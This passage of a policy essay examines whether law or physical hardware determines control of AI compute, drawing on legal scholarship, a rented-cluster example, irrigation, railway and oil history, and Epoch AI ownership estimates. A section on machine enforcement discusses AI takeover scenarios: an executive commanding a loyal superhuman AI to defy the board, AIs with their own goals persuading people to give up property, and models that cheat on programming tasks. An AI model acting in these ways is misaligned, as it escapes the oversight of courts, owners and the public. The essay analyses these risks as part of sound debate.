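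Compute owners fit this pattern well. The same company might ask the police to pursue a hacker and a court to enforce a lease, while asking the county not to enforce noise rules against its generators. An owner who escaped the state would escape the noise rules, but would also have to deal with the hacker and the defaulting tenant without police or courts.

### Politics built into the machine

The rival view is that technology itself determines political arrangements, whatever the law says. Its best-known statement is the political theorist Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), which distinguishes two ways this can happen.

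Designers sometimes settle a dispute by building the answer into a thing. Winner's example was the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. He followed a biographer's claim that the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out buses, and with them the poor and Black New Yorkers who travelled by bus. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later objected that the law already barred buses from the parkways. If so, Winner's most famous example of political design is partly an example of regulation. The idea doesn't depend on this example, though. A chip that stops working when a regulator sends a signal would also be political by design in this sense.

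In other cases a technology seems to require a certain kind of authority, or at least to suit it, whoever designs it. Winner's clearest example was the atomic bomb, which is unsafe without strict central control. A large cluster is a little like this, because somebody has to schedule 100,000 accelerators working on one task, and the users could not do it by vote. But Winner also distinguished the authority needed inside a technical system from the politics of the society around it. A power station needs a strict control room whether a city or a private company owns it, and a cluster's need for a single operator likewise does not determine who appoints that operator.

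The law professor James Grimmelmann comes closer to the physical version of the thesis, writing in *Anarchy, Status Updates, and Utopia* (2014) that "whoever controls the software makes the rules". One of his examples is Marc Bragg, who in 2006 paid $300 at auction for a plot of virtual land in the online world Second Life. The company that ran it alleged fraud. A government would have had to take Bragg to court, but the company's administrators simply removed his name from the database of land titles, then took the rest of his land and auctioned it. Grimmelmann calls this technical power. He thinks it differs importantly from legal power because fallible people have to carry out a legal threat, and others can bribe, persuade, distract or resist them, which is impossible with a database entry.

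An owner who cancels a tenant's logins has the same power over a cluster. But Grimmelmann also argues that technical power rests on social power. Changes to a database matter only to people who want something the database controls, usually each other's company. Facebook's users put up with its decisions because their friends are there. The company's servers would be worth little if everyone left together, but that is hard to arrange because nobody wants to go first. Public pressure can also reverse a technical decision. When the payment company PayPal froze $45,000 in donations to Mailpile, an email project, bad publicity got the money released. Courts can intervene too. When Bragg sued, a federal judge refused to hold him to the arbitration clause in Second Life's terms.

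The owner of a cluster has a hold on developers because compute is scarce. That hold can be stronger than a social network's hold on its users during a shortage, but much weaker afterwards, because a developer can move to another data centre without having to persuade anyone else to move too.

### The laws that hold a platform up

Grimmelmann's examples make the software look like the source of control. Two legal scholars, Amy Kapczynski and Julie Cohen, have examined such companies doctrine by doctrine and found law involved in nearly everything they do. Kapczynski's *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020) reviews two books on the power of technology companies. One, by Shoshana Zuboff, holds that companies like Google flourished through "lawlessness". Kapczynski disagrees, drawing on the other book, by Cohen.

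Nobody owns data in the ordinary sense, since copyright does not cover facts, but companies get the practical benefits of ownership by combining weaker rights. They keep data and algorithms on their own machines, where outsiders cannot see them. Contract law binds users to agreements they click through without reading, which may forbid research into how the service works. The federal anti-hacking statute has made some breaches of these agreements crimes. Trade secrecy law protects what stays hidden, and it has expanded. A standard legal summary of 1939 described a trade secret as something in continuous use in a business, such as a formula or a machine pattern. A model statute of 1979 dropped the continuous-use requirement and covered almost any valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to hide. Congress added a federal trade secret law in 2016.

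Even the freedom to collect data is a legal choice. Kapczynski revisits a 1990 case in which doctors had turned a leukaemia patient's cells into a patented and potentially very valuable cell line without telling him. The California Supreme Court held that the patient, John Moore, had no property claim to the cells, largely because it feared that such a claim would hinder medical research. The law protects a company that gathers unclaimed material as much as it protects a landowner.

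Guggenberger (2026), in *The Platform-Property Paradox*, sorts the doctrines into five layers around platforms such as Amazon and Facebook:

- Contract law lets a platform bind millions of people to terms that they cannot negotiate.
- Patents and trade secrets protect the way the service works.
- Privacy law, oddly, helps platforms too, because users consent to the platform's use of their data while competitors remain shut out.
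- Trespass and anti-hacking laws punish people who enter without permission.
- Section 230 of the Communications Act shields platforms from liability for what users post.

Together these give a platform the power to exclude, which is the core of ownership. Guggenberger compares platforms with the English language, which about 1.5 billion people speak. Like a platform, English becomes more useful with every new speaker, but nobody can charge people to use it, because no law gives anyone the right to exclude them. He infers that the law, more than the technology, explains why a few companies dominate. When the Supreme Court narrowed the federal anti-hacking statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), platforms lost some of their power to exclude without any change to their servers.

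This analysis applies only partly to compute, because physical locks protect chips far better than they protect information. A platform also gains value as people join, whereas each new user of a full cluster has to wait for someone else to finish. Guggenberger lists data centres among the causes of concentration that his reforms would not directly address. The law behind a cluster is older and simpler, mostly title, leases, loans and trespass. But the models that run on it are information, so they depend on trade secrecy and anti-hacking law, as platforms do.

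### A rented cluster of 100,000 accelerators

Consider 100,000 H100s in an American county. One company owns the building and the chips, and another rents all of them for five years. At the rate given earlier, the servers that hold the chips draw more than 125 megawatts, before networking and cooling. State laws and contracts vary, but the usual position is roughly this:

| Who can stop it | Physical act | Legal right | Main legal limit |
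|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Cuts power to the racks or cancels the tenant's logins | Title, plus lease clauses on non-payment and forbidden uses | Owes damages for cutting off a tenant who has kept to the lease |
| Tenant | Halts its own jobs and deletes its models | The lease, and its rights in the models | Usually has to go on paying, and has no right to shut the building |
| Power utility | Opens the breakers on the line to the site | Terms of service covering non-payment, danger to the grid and emergency shortages | Must generally serve customers who pay and meet its terms |
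| County | Refuses a permit, or sends an inspector and then a sheriff with a court order | Zoning, building and fire codes, under powers from the state | Can rarely withdraw approval from a finished building that complies, and the state may overrule it |
| National government | Orders a shutdown, or sends marshals to take the site | An act of Congress, a court order or emergency powers | Must follow due process and pay for property it takes for public use |

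The physical ability to stop the cluster and the right to do so belong to different parties. The utility could cut the site's power in a moment, but it has no general right to disconnect a paying customer whose business it dislikes. Gas turbines on the site would weaken the utility's threat, though the owner would then depend on a gas supplier. The county is strongest before construction, when it loses little by refusing, and much weaker once the building is finished. If the owner defaults on a loan secured by the chips, American commercial law also lets the lender disable them where they stand, without going to court first, provided that it does not breach the peace.

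The law limits even the national government, which has the most force. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held that he had no authority to do so without authorization from Congress. The owners had no means of resisting the army, but they got their mills back because Truman was prepared to respect their legal right to them.

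Each of the five can stop the cluster but cannot run it alone. It keeps running mostly because contracts, regulations and the prospect of a lawsuit deter them from stopping it. An owner who relied on physical power alone would face a utility, a county and a government that could use physical power too.

Without the law, the company that owns a cluster might not keep control of it. A company can act only through people whom its directors have authority to instruct, and the directors probably work in another city. If nobody enforced employment contracts, company law or title, control of the cluster would pass to the technicians and guards on site, or to whoever could threaten them.

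### The same machines under other laws

If Congress imposed **common carriage**, the rule that has applied to railways and telephone companies, the owner would have to serve every customer who paid the posted price, on equal terms. It could still charge for the use of its machines, but it could no longer cut off a customer for competing with it or annoying it. It would lose much of its power to set terms, even though its chips, cables and staff had stayed the same.

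Guggenberger proposes something similar for dominant platforms, replacing their protection under a *property rule* with protection under a *liability rule*. A property rule lets an owner refuse entry and have a court enforce the refusal. A liability rule lets others in without the owner's consent, provided they pay for the harm they cause. This would be harder with compute. A social network can admit a rival's users at modest cost, but a full cluster can admit a new tenant only by removing an existing one. During a shortage somebody has to decide who waits, so common carriage would give some of the owner's discretion to whoever wrote the rules for the queue.

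Under **public ownership**, the government would become the tenant's landlord. Compensation for a campus the size of the one in Abilene could run to tens of billions of dollars. The government might be more constrained than a private landlord in some ways. The First Amendment restrains governments and not private companies, so a public owner would have trouble refusing a customer because of its politics, as a private owner generally can. But a government that already controls the police would also control the chips, which should worry anyone who fears an AI-enabled coup by a head of state.

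Licensing would leave ownership unchanged but forbid anyone to run a cluster above a certain size without permission. The permission could carry conditions on security or on how the chips are used, and it could bind the tenant as well as the owner. An owner who lost the licence would keep the machines but not be allowed to run them. Cohen had seen something similar happen to brewers and distillers, who lost many millions of dollars when Prohibition made their trade illegal, and he argued that the state did not owe them compensation. He also described a tenement owner as in effect a public official, with duties to light the halls and provide fire escapes. A licensed owner of compute would be a public official in much the same sense.

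These laws would not add chips, change how many calculations the cluster can do per second, or change how much people need it. But the law strongly influences who controls the computing power that the hardware provides.

A new law would still need people to carry it out, however. An owner that resented it could be slow to hand over passwords, its engineers could resign, and tenants could delete their models before the government took over. A government that wanted to run the cluster, not just shut it down, would need many of these people to cooperate. Whoever knows how to run the machines therefore has some bargaining power that does not depend on legal ownership, at least until the government finds replacements.

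Changing the law may be harder still. Kapczynski argues that American courts have increasingly put the legal sources of private power beyond the reach of voters. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for which the government must pay. A federal appeals court relied on that decision in 2002 to strike down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of cigarettes. Other courts have treated software as speech under the First Amendment. Cluster operators could raise both objections to a licensing scheme that made them disclose how their systems work. So an owner's power can come entirely from law and still be very difficult to remove.

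### When machines do the enforcing

All of this assumes that somebody will carry out a court's order. Defenders of the enforcement version reply that law binds owners only because people enforce it, and that an owner whose machines could do the enforcing could ignore the courts. Grimmelmann's contrast between legal threats and technical power lends this reply some support. If people can resist legal power because its human enforcers are fallible, then a ruler who replaced those enforcers with machines would have the kind of power over a country that Second Life's owner had over Marc Bragg's land.

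But legal title to 100,000 accelerators would not be enough for the cluster's owner to defy the marshals. The machines would have to do the work, obey the owner rather than the tenant, and outmatch the government's machines. They would also have to keep working after somebody cut the power line or the network, and within a few years the owner would need new chips from suppliers in other countries.

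Machine enforcement could also make the law stricter. An AI system trained to follow court orders would not take a bribe from its owner, and might refuse an illegal instruction that a frightened employee would have obeyed. Its designers could build the law into the system, much as Robert Moses is said to have kept buses off his parkways by building low bridges. But Grimmelmann argues that people with enough social power can always change a technical design, so the protection would last only as long as the people able to retrain the system wanted it to.

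In a far-fetched version of this problem, some writers on AI expect advanced AI to enlarge the economy so much that a few shares in an AI company could one day buy a galaxy, and they discuss how to divide the galaxies fairly. Sceptics answer that property rights are records in government databases and last only while someone strong enough enforces them. The Aztecs were rich, but their wealth did not stop Spain from taking their gold. The sceptics also doubt that a chief executive with a loyal superhuman AI would resign because the board cited the company's bylaws. An AI with its own goals would have even less reason to respect shareholders' rights, and could probably persuade people to sign their property away. Several such AIs might respect one another's property, as states respect one another's borders, but not the property of humans. Even a benevolent AI might see no reason to preserve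 the existing distribution of wealth.

The main reply is that an AI does not have to be either hostile or perfectly good. Companies already train models to follow written specifications that tell them to serve users and obey the law. If that approach keeps working, a superhuman AI might behave like a conscientious employee, and the existing order, including money, might survive simply because nobody had time to replace it. An executive who wanted the AI's personal loyalty would have to get the change past safety staff, shareholders and officials, and would face prison if the attempt failed.

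Critics find this too trusting. Models trained on such documents still cheat on programming tasks, so it is unclear whether they would follow the rules under pressure. A chief executive could also put loyal people in key posts, which is largely how Stalin gained control of the Soviet state. Or the whole company might prefer an AI that served the company over one that served the law, and then there would be no honest colleagues to expose the plot.

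Nobody can settle this yet, because it depends on how well future systems will follow their training and who will oversee that training. The two sides disagree less about ownership than they appear to. The sceptics think that power will belong to the AI or to whoever commands it. Their main opponent argues only that property could survive, as one possibility among many, and in the scenario he points to, even the richest investor ranks below the small group of people who control the AIs.

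## What irrigation, railways and oil show about control of a scarce input

Arguments about machine enforcers rest on forecasts, but there are many past cases of people controlling something that others could not do without. Of these, irrigation gives the strongest support for the view that power comes from the input itself. American railways show what a legislature can do to private owners, and oil shows what happens when control passes from companies to governments.

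### Water and despots

In *Oriental Despotism* (1957), the historian Karl Wittfogel argued that farming in dry regions needed dams and canals too large for a village to build. He thought that only a strong central authority could assemble the labour, and that whoever controlled the waterworks could make everyone downstream obey. His examples included ancient Egypt, Mesopotamia, China and the Andean civilisations. Adam Smith, John Stuart Mill and Karl Marx had noticed the same pattern.

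Archaeologists and anthropologists objected that states appeared centuries, sometimes millennia, before large-scale irrigation. That is a serious problem for Wittfogel's account of where states came from, but societies that depended on irrigation may still have become more autocratic than others and stayed that way.

Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2012), in *Irrigation and Autocracy*, tested this weaker claim statistically. They used soil, temperature and rainfall to calculate the share of each country's arable land on which irrigation would more than double the harvest. The share is 1 for Egypt, 0.42 for Argentina and 0 for the United Kingdom. They used this measure rather than the number of canals because a despot who can conscript labour can build canals more easily, so autocracy might cause irrigation. They then compared the share with each country's average score from 1991 to 2010 on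 the Polity index, which runs from -10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic).

Across 160 countries, those with full irrigation potential scored 9.7 points lower than those with none. The gap shrank to about 7 points after adjustment for continent, income, oil production, colonial history and other factors, and Bentzen and colleagues (2017) put it at about 6 in the published version. The effect is large enough that, by the earlier 7-point estimate, irrigation history accounts for the whole difference in 2010 between Algeria, which scored 2, and Turkey, which scored 7.

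They also looked at 770 farming societies that ethnographers had described, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In 40 of these, an elite owed its position to control of scarce resources, especially land. Full irrigation potential made such an elite about 17 percentage points more likely, or about 32 points when comparing societies within the same language group.

The statistics support a link between irrigation and autocracy, but they do not isolate its cause. One possible cause is that a few guards at the head of a canal can cut off everybody downstream, whereas nobody can withhold rain. Another is that irrigation made harvests easier to tax. Egyptian officials could predict the crop from the height of the Nile flood and set the tax in advance. The 2017 version emphasises landowners, who monopolised both water and fields and later had the means to resist democracy. Landowners'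 resistance is only a tendency, since *Landowners and Democracy* points out that powerful landed elites have supported moves towards democracy in Britain, Colombia and Thailand, among other places.

The closest parallel to a private owner of compute comes from Persia in the 1920s. A wealthy family could buy desert land, pay for a water system and attract hundreds of tenants, whom one geographer described as "easily reduced to virtual slavery". These families controlled the water, but they also owned the land, and the state let them treat tenants this way.

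### Canals run by their users

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which farmers managed irrigation themselves. In 1435, for example, 84 farmers who shared two canals near Valencia agreed on written rules. Valencia's farmers still elect their canal officials, and a court of farmers meets weekly to settle disputes over water. Bentzen and colleagues accept that such systems exist but call them unstable and short-lived compared with centralised ones. Valencia's long history counts against that argument, but it may be unusual, since rulers could have seized many similar systems that left fewer records.

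Ostrom and the economist Roy Gardner studied irrigation in Nepal and found a possible reason why powerful users share. Farmers near the head of a canal can take all the water they want before it reaches those at the tail. But floods regularly wreck headworks made of stone and brush, and repairs need many workers, so the farmers at the head share water in return for labour. Where outside agencies had built permanent headworks, the farmers at the head no longer needed this help, and those at the tail tended to get less water.

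The upstream farmers always had the physical advantage, but their need for other people's work restrained them. This is a small-scale version of the enforcement argument, although a few hundred farmers with a broken dam differ greatly from a government with an army.

Irrigation's political effects have lasted for centuries and seem to have outlived the dependence on irrigation that produced them, since farming is now a small part of most economies. Bentzen and colleagues think irrigation helped certain groups gain land and office, which those groups then used to protect themselves. They do not think a change of climate would suddenly make Sweden autocratic. Owners of compute might similarly keep some influence after their hardware stopped being scarce, if they had used the scarcity to change laws and institutions.

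### Railways and their customers

In the United States after the Civil War, many farm towns had only one railway. Farmers there had to accept the company's terms or let their grain rot. Railways often charged more to ship goods a short distance from such a town than to ship them farther on the same line between cities where they had competitors. They also formed pools to divide traffic and keep rates up, and gave secret discounts to large shippers.

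Some of those shippers were powerful enough to set terms for the railways. In 1872 several lines agreed to give a group of oil refiners, including John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, rebates on their own shipments and a payment for every barrel their competitors shipped. Oil producers boycotted the group, the railways abandoned the contracts, and Pennsylvania revoked the charter of the company behind the scheme before it shipped any oil. A very large tenant may similarly be able to set terms for the owner of a data centre.

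The railways' position rested on physical scarcity, because a second line to a small town was rarely profitable, but they also received a great deal of public help. Governments gave them land and the power to buy more from unwilling sellers. When a strike stopped trains around Chicago in 1894, federal troops helped get them running again.

State legislatures tried to control rates, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate journeys that crossed their borders. Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. The Act required rates to be "reasonable and just", made railways publish them, and banned pools and discriminatory rebates. A railway could no longer charge more for a short journey than for a longer one over the same line in similar circumstances. The Act also created the Interstate Commerce Commission to hear complaints.

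For almost twenty years the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 achieved much less than shippers had hoped. The Interstate Commerce Commission had to ask a court to enforce its orders, and railways could delay a case for years. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not given the Commission power to set rates. That year it also held that competition at the far end of a line could justify charging more for a shorter journey than for a longer one. By a common count, railways won fifteen of the sixteen Commission cases that the Supreme Court decided up to 1905.

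The Hepburn Act of 1906 changed who had to go to court. When a shipper complained, the Commission could now set a maximum rate, and the railway had to obey unless it persuaded a judge to block the order. The Act also barred railways from carrying most goods that they produced themselves, because a railway that owned coal mines could favour its own coal. Cloud companies that develop AI models and also rent compute to rival developers have a similar conflict of interest. (The Supreme Court soon read this part of the Act narrowly, so railways could go on carrying coal from companies whose shares they owned.)

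The best railway parallel to a compute bottleneck is probably St Louis, where lines from east and west met at the Mississippi. From 1889 a group of railways bought the bridges, the main ferry and the terminals, until no other line could cross the river there or enter the city without using the group's property. By the time the federal government sued, fourteen of the two dozen railways serving the city owned the group's company, the Terminal Railroad Association.

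In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the Supreme Court accepted that a single terminal system was efficient and did not immediately break it up. It ordered the owners to admit any other railway as a joint owner on fair terms, and to let lines that did not join use the facilities on terms as nearly equal as possible. Crossings were as scarce as before, but the owners could no longer use them to shut out competitors. Lawyers later built a general doctrine of "essential facilities" on this case. In 2004 the Supreme Court said that it had never recognised the doctrine, so an AI developer refused by a chip owner could not count on it.

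Private railway owners therefore set terms with little effective federal restraint for about 35 years, from the early 1870s to 1906. The courts protected that freedom for much of the period, and legislation then ended it. Regulation also benefited the owners in some ways. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued that many railway executives wanted federal regulation because competition was driving their rates down. Railways supported a 1903 law against rebates, for instance, because rebates were costing them money. From 1920 the Commission could also set minimum rates, which protected carriers from one another. Congress abolished the Commission in 1995.

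### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Oil has attracted much more statistical research. Political scientist Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) tested whether fuel exports as a share of a country's economy predicted how democratic it would be five years later. The study covered 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and controlled for income, religion, previous political system and other factors. By his estimate, a country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points on a 10-point scale of democracy. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect.

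His main explanation was that oil money goes to the government without passing through taxpayers. A ruler with oil can keep taxes low, reward supporters and pay for a larger army. The data fitted the tax explanation fairly well and gave some support to the military one. The intelligence curse applies the same reasoning to revenue from AI.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, doubted that oil causes authoritarianism. Oil states differ from other states in many lasting ways, such as how their governments formed, so comparing them can make one of these differences look like an effect of oil. Using data going back to 1800, Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself over time. They found that more oil was not associated with less democracy, and in some tests it was associated with slightly more. Of the 53 countries they examined that relied on natural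 resources, only eight followed the pattern that Ross's theory predicts, 19 became more democratic as resource income grew, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

Andersen and Ross (2014) used the same data to reply, in *The Big Oil Change*, that countries produced hardly any oil for most of the two centuries. No country produced $100 worth per person in a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Andersen and Ross also pointed out that studying only resource-rich countries cannot show what would have happened to them without resources. Many had become more democratic since the 1970s, but countries without oil had democratized further and faster.

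In their reply, oil is linked to fewer transitions to democracy only after 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, an autocracy had about a 1.7 per cent chance of becoming democratic in any given year, whether or not it had oil. From 1981 to 2002, the chance was 3.7 per cent for autocracies with little or no oil, 1.6 per cent for oil producers, and 0.7 per cent for those producing more than $500 worth of oil per person.

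Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a transfer of control. Until the 1970s, seven Western companies controlled most of the trade and kept much of the profit. Then governments across the developing world took over the companies' local assets or forced them to renegotiate. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. They admit they cannot prove this was the cause, because they lack reliable data on nationalisation in each country. The effect is also modest. Oil explains well under 1 per cent of the changes in democracy within countries since 1945, and perhaps 3 per cent among oil producers since the mid-1980s.

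Lall's *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* gives another reason for the conflicting results. Autocracies publish fewer statistics than democracies, and researchers usually drop a country for any year with missing data, which removes many of the autocracies they want to study. Lall filled the gaps with multiple imputation, a method that estimates each missing value several times and carries the uncertainty into the result. Across seven influential studies, this mostly supported Andersen and Ross's finding that oil hindered democracy, but only after the nationalisations. The same correction undermined Ross's original 2001 finding.

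This did not end the dispute. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that any curse is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Some of the small Gulf states may be independent only because oil won them foreign protection, while neighbours without oil were absorbed into larger states and so are missing from the data. Menaldo (2016), in *The Institutions Curse*, argues instead that bad institutions cause resource dependence, because countries that have them fail to develop other industries. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, say that researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier.

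Oil probably helps some existing autocrats stay in power once the state collects the money, but there is much less reason to think it turns democracies into autocracies. Swenson and Schmoll found in *Ballots over Barrels* that a huge recent oil discovery in Guyana had not transformed the country's politics in the way the theory predicts.

### Who controlled the wells

Foreign companies held power over oil for roughly half a century, under concessions that governments had granted and could in principle cancel. Iran tried this in 1951 by nationalising the British company that ran its industry. The large companies boycotted Iranian oil, exports collapsed, and in 1953 the United States and Britain helped to overthrow the prime minister. A consortium of Western companies then took over running the fields. During the dispute, Iran possessed the wells and owned them under its own law, but it lacked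 tankers, buyers and powerful allies.

The governments that took over their oil industries in the 1970s had a better market. Demand had outgrown new discoveries, and exporters were acting together through the OPEC cartel, so customers could not easily buy elsewhere. Changes in the law moved profits from companies to governments, but scarcity allowed the new laws to work. Control of the input and control of the law each failed in some countries where the other was missing.

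Oil also offers a partial test of whether a ruler with enough money can do without popular cooperation. The Shah of Iran had an enormous oil income and spent much of it on the armed forces. Smith and Waldner quote the sociologist Theda Skocpol's observation that he did not rule in alliance with any independent social class. In late 1978 striking oil workers cut off most of Iran's oil exports, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and his government fell. He still needed oil workers and soldiers, and a ruler in his position could ignore them only if AI replaced both.

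### How compute differs

The railway bridge that opened at St Louis in 1874 still carries trains, and a large oil field can produce for decades. But accelerators fall behind within a few years, so the owner of a leading cluster must keep buying new ones, mostly from a handful of suppliers in other countries. Those suppliers, and the governments that license their exports, have an influence over the owner that no supplier had over a Persian landlord.

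This also makes compute less rewarding to seize. A government that nationalised an oil field in 1974 could sell its oil for many years. A nationalised cluster would be valuable at first, but the government would soon need new chips from suppliers that might refuse to deal with it, much as the oil companies refused to deal with Iran in 1951.

Rapid ageing of hardware weakens its owner's control but also leaves less time for the law to respond. Nineteen years passed between the Interstate Commerce Act and the Hepburn Act. If regulators took that long with compute, several generations of hardware would go out of use before the rules were finished, although the same companies might still own the new machines.

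AI developers can also switch suppliers more easily than farmers or railway customers could. A farmer could not move to another river, and a town with one railway had no alternative nearby. An AI developer can rent chips in another country over a network if someone has spare capacity and the law allows it. This makes individual owners less powerful, but it also makes them harder to regulate, because a data centre abroad may be outside the jurisdiction of the government whose citizens depend on it.

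Three inputs are too few to show how often control of something scarce gives lasting power. They are also a biased selection, since historians pay more attention to water and oil than to inputs whose owners never gained much influence. The outcomes differ too, because irrigation and oil researchers score how democratic a whole country is, while the railway evidence is about what private companies could charge. The United States of the 1880s scores at or near the top of the Polity index, even though many of its farmers had to accept whatever terms the local railway offered.

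## Who owns, rents and supplies the world's AI compute

No company or group can shut every competitor out of AI compute, as the railways that owned the crossings at St Louis could shut competitors out of the city. Five companies own most AI compute, but two of the leading developers own almost none of what they use, and all of these companies depend on a few suppliers of parts.

### Counting other people's chips

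Companies rarely disclose how many accelerators they buy, so Epoch AI estimates ownership mostly from financial data. It divides chip makers' reported revenue by estimated average prices to estimate the number of chips sold, then allocates those chips among buyers. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending. It attributes about 21 per cent of Nvidia's 2025 data centre revenue to Microsoft, 13 per cent to Meta, and about 9 per cent each to Amazon and Google. It counts Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium accelerators as owned by the companies that designed them.

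Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google was the largest owner, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of these. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world total.

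Epoch AI revises its estimates as better information arrives. It first put the five companies' share at about two-thirds. In April 2026 it found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about 5 per cent. Correcting that error is about enough to explain the rise to 71 per cent. A month earlier, Epoch AI had cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes.

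Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list that runs to 3 December 2026, includes no newer ownership estimate, so the figures are almost a year old in a market that changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That equals 40 per cent of the compute Google owned nine months earlier, though some of those TPUs may have gone to other buyers.

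The 71 per cent is the best evidence for the owners' side of the argument. A developer that wants a great deal of compute will usually have to deal with one of the five. But it has fewer than five landlords to choose from, because Meta had no cloud business in 2025 and kept its chips for itself. The hyperscalers have landlords of their own, too. Broadband Breakfast's *Hyperscale Data Centers to Reach 67% of Global Capacity by 2031* (2026) reports figures from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, in which nearly 60 per cent of hyperscalers' data centre capacity is in buildings they own. Other companies own the rest. (Synergy counts data centres of every kind, and hyperscalers run 48 per cent of that total, so AI compute is considerably more concentrated than computing in general.)

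### The people who use it

In September 2026 Epoch AI published separate estimates of how much compute the largest American developers use. The table gives the medians and 90 per cent confidence ranges from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), along with the main owners of the hardware.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90 per cent range | Main owners |
|---|---|---|---|
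| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

OpenAI may have been slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but the ranges overlap too much to be sure. The evidence varies widely in quality. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted into chips by assuming that OpenAI's fleet had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of spending on cloud compute, gave nearly the same answer, 1.64 million. The figure for Anthropic starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told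 its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may be biased about a competitor, but Anthropic's reported spending, about 42 per cent of OpenAI's, would suggest an even bigger gap between the two companies.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that 1.58 million H100-equivalents served Google DeepMind. Google had bought about 5.0 million H100-equivalents, of which about 69 per cent, or 3.4 million, were installed and running. Epoch AI estimates that 46 per cent of the running chips served DeepMind, but this share is partly guesswork and could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

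Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. Some of that ran its Gemini models for business customers, and Google rented out the rest, including to Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini. Other Google chips run recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements each person sees. Meta, which owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, probably used around half of the chips it had running this way. Recommender systems already give an owner of compute some influence over what a huge number of people read and watch, and the companies that rent its chips have no say in it.

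The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running worldwide at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install after sale, which puts the five developers' share at a little under 40 per cent. If installation takes six months, about 12 million were running and their share was about half.

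### Who needs whom

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, which puts them in a weak position if an owner turns against them. The risk is clearer for Anthropic. At the end of 2025, an Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 chips. If Anthropic was the only user, about 40 per cent of its compute was at that one site.

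Anthropic has since spread its risk across more suppliers, which leaves each of them slightly less able to dictate terms. In 2026 it signed larger contracts with Amazon and Google, began renting from CoreWeave (a smaller cloud company that specialises in AI), and agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of Colossus 2. OpenAI has likewise added Google and Amazon to its suppliers.

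The Colossus deal illustrates the balance of power between owner and tenant during a shortage. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025, and Epoch AI suspects the price includes a large premium. These terms favour the owner, SpaceXAI, but it also changed its business to rent out chips it had bought for its own models, and a tenant that pays this much is difficult to replace. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

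If the largest tenants keep growing, owners may come to depend on them. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 per cent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's compute was quadrupling each year while the world's tripled. In a deliberately simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that the pair start at 20 per cent and keep growing a third faster than everyone else, which would take them to 40 per cent in about two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. An owner who evicted one of them would then have few other customers able to use the capacity.

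Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI falls between owning and renting. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers, using capacity that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI probably cannot redirect those chips to its research, and since April 2026 it has received no share of the revenue. Microsoft therefore has more power than a landlord that can only withhold chips, because it can also run a leading model itself. But its right to do so depends on a contract, and OpenAI still trains the models, so Microsoft does not decide how the next one will behave.

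### Concentration, step by step

The share held by the top five is a crude measure, because it is the same whether the five are equal or one is much larger than the rest. The HHI, the sum of squared percentage shares, is higher when one company dominates. Suppose that Google owns 25 per cent of compute, Meta 10, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle 12 each, an even split that is a simplification but gives the correct total of 71. The squares add up to 1,157 (625 + 100 + 3 × 144), and the many smaller owners of the other 29 per cent would add little. If one company owned the whole 71 per cent, its square alone would be 5,041.

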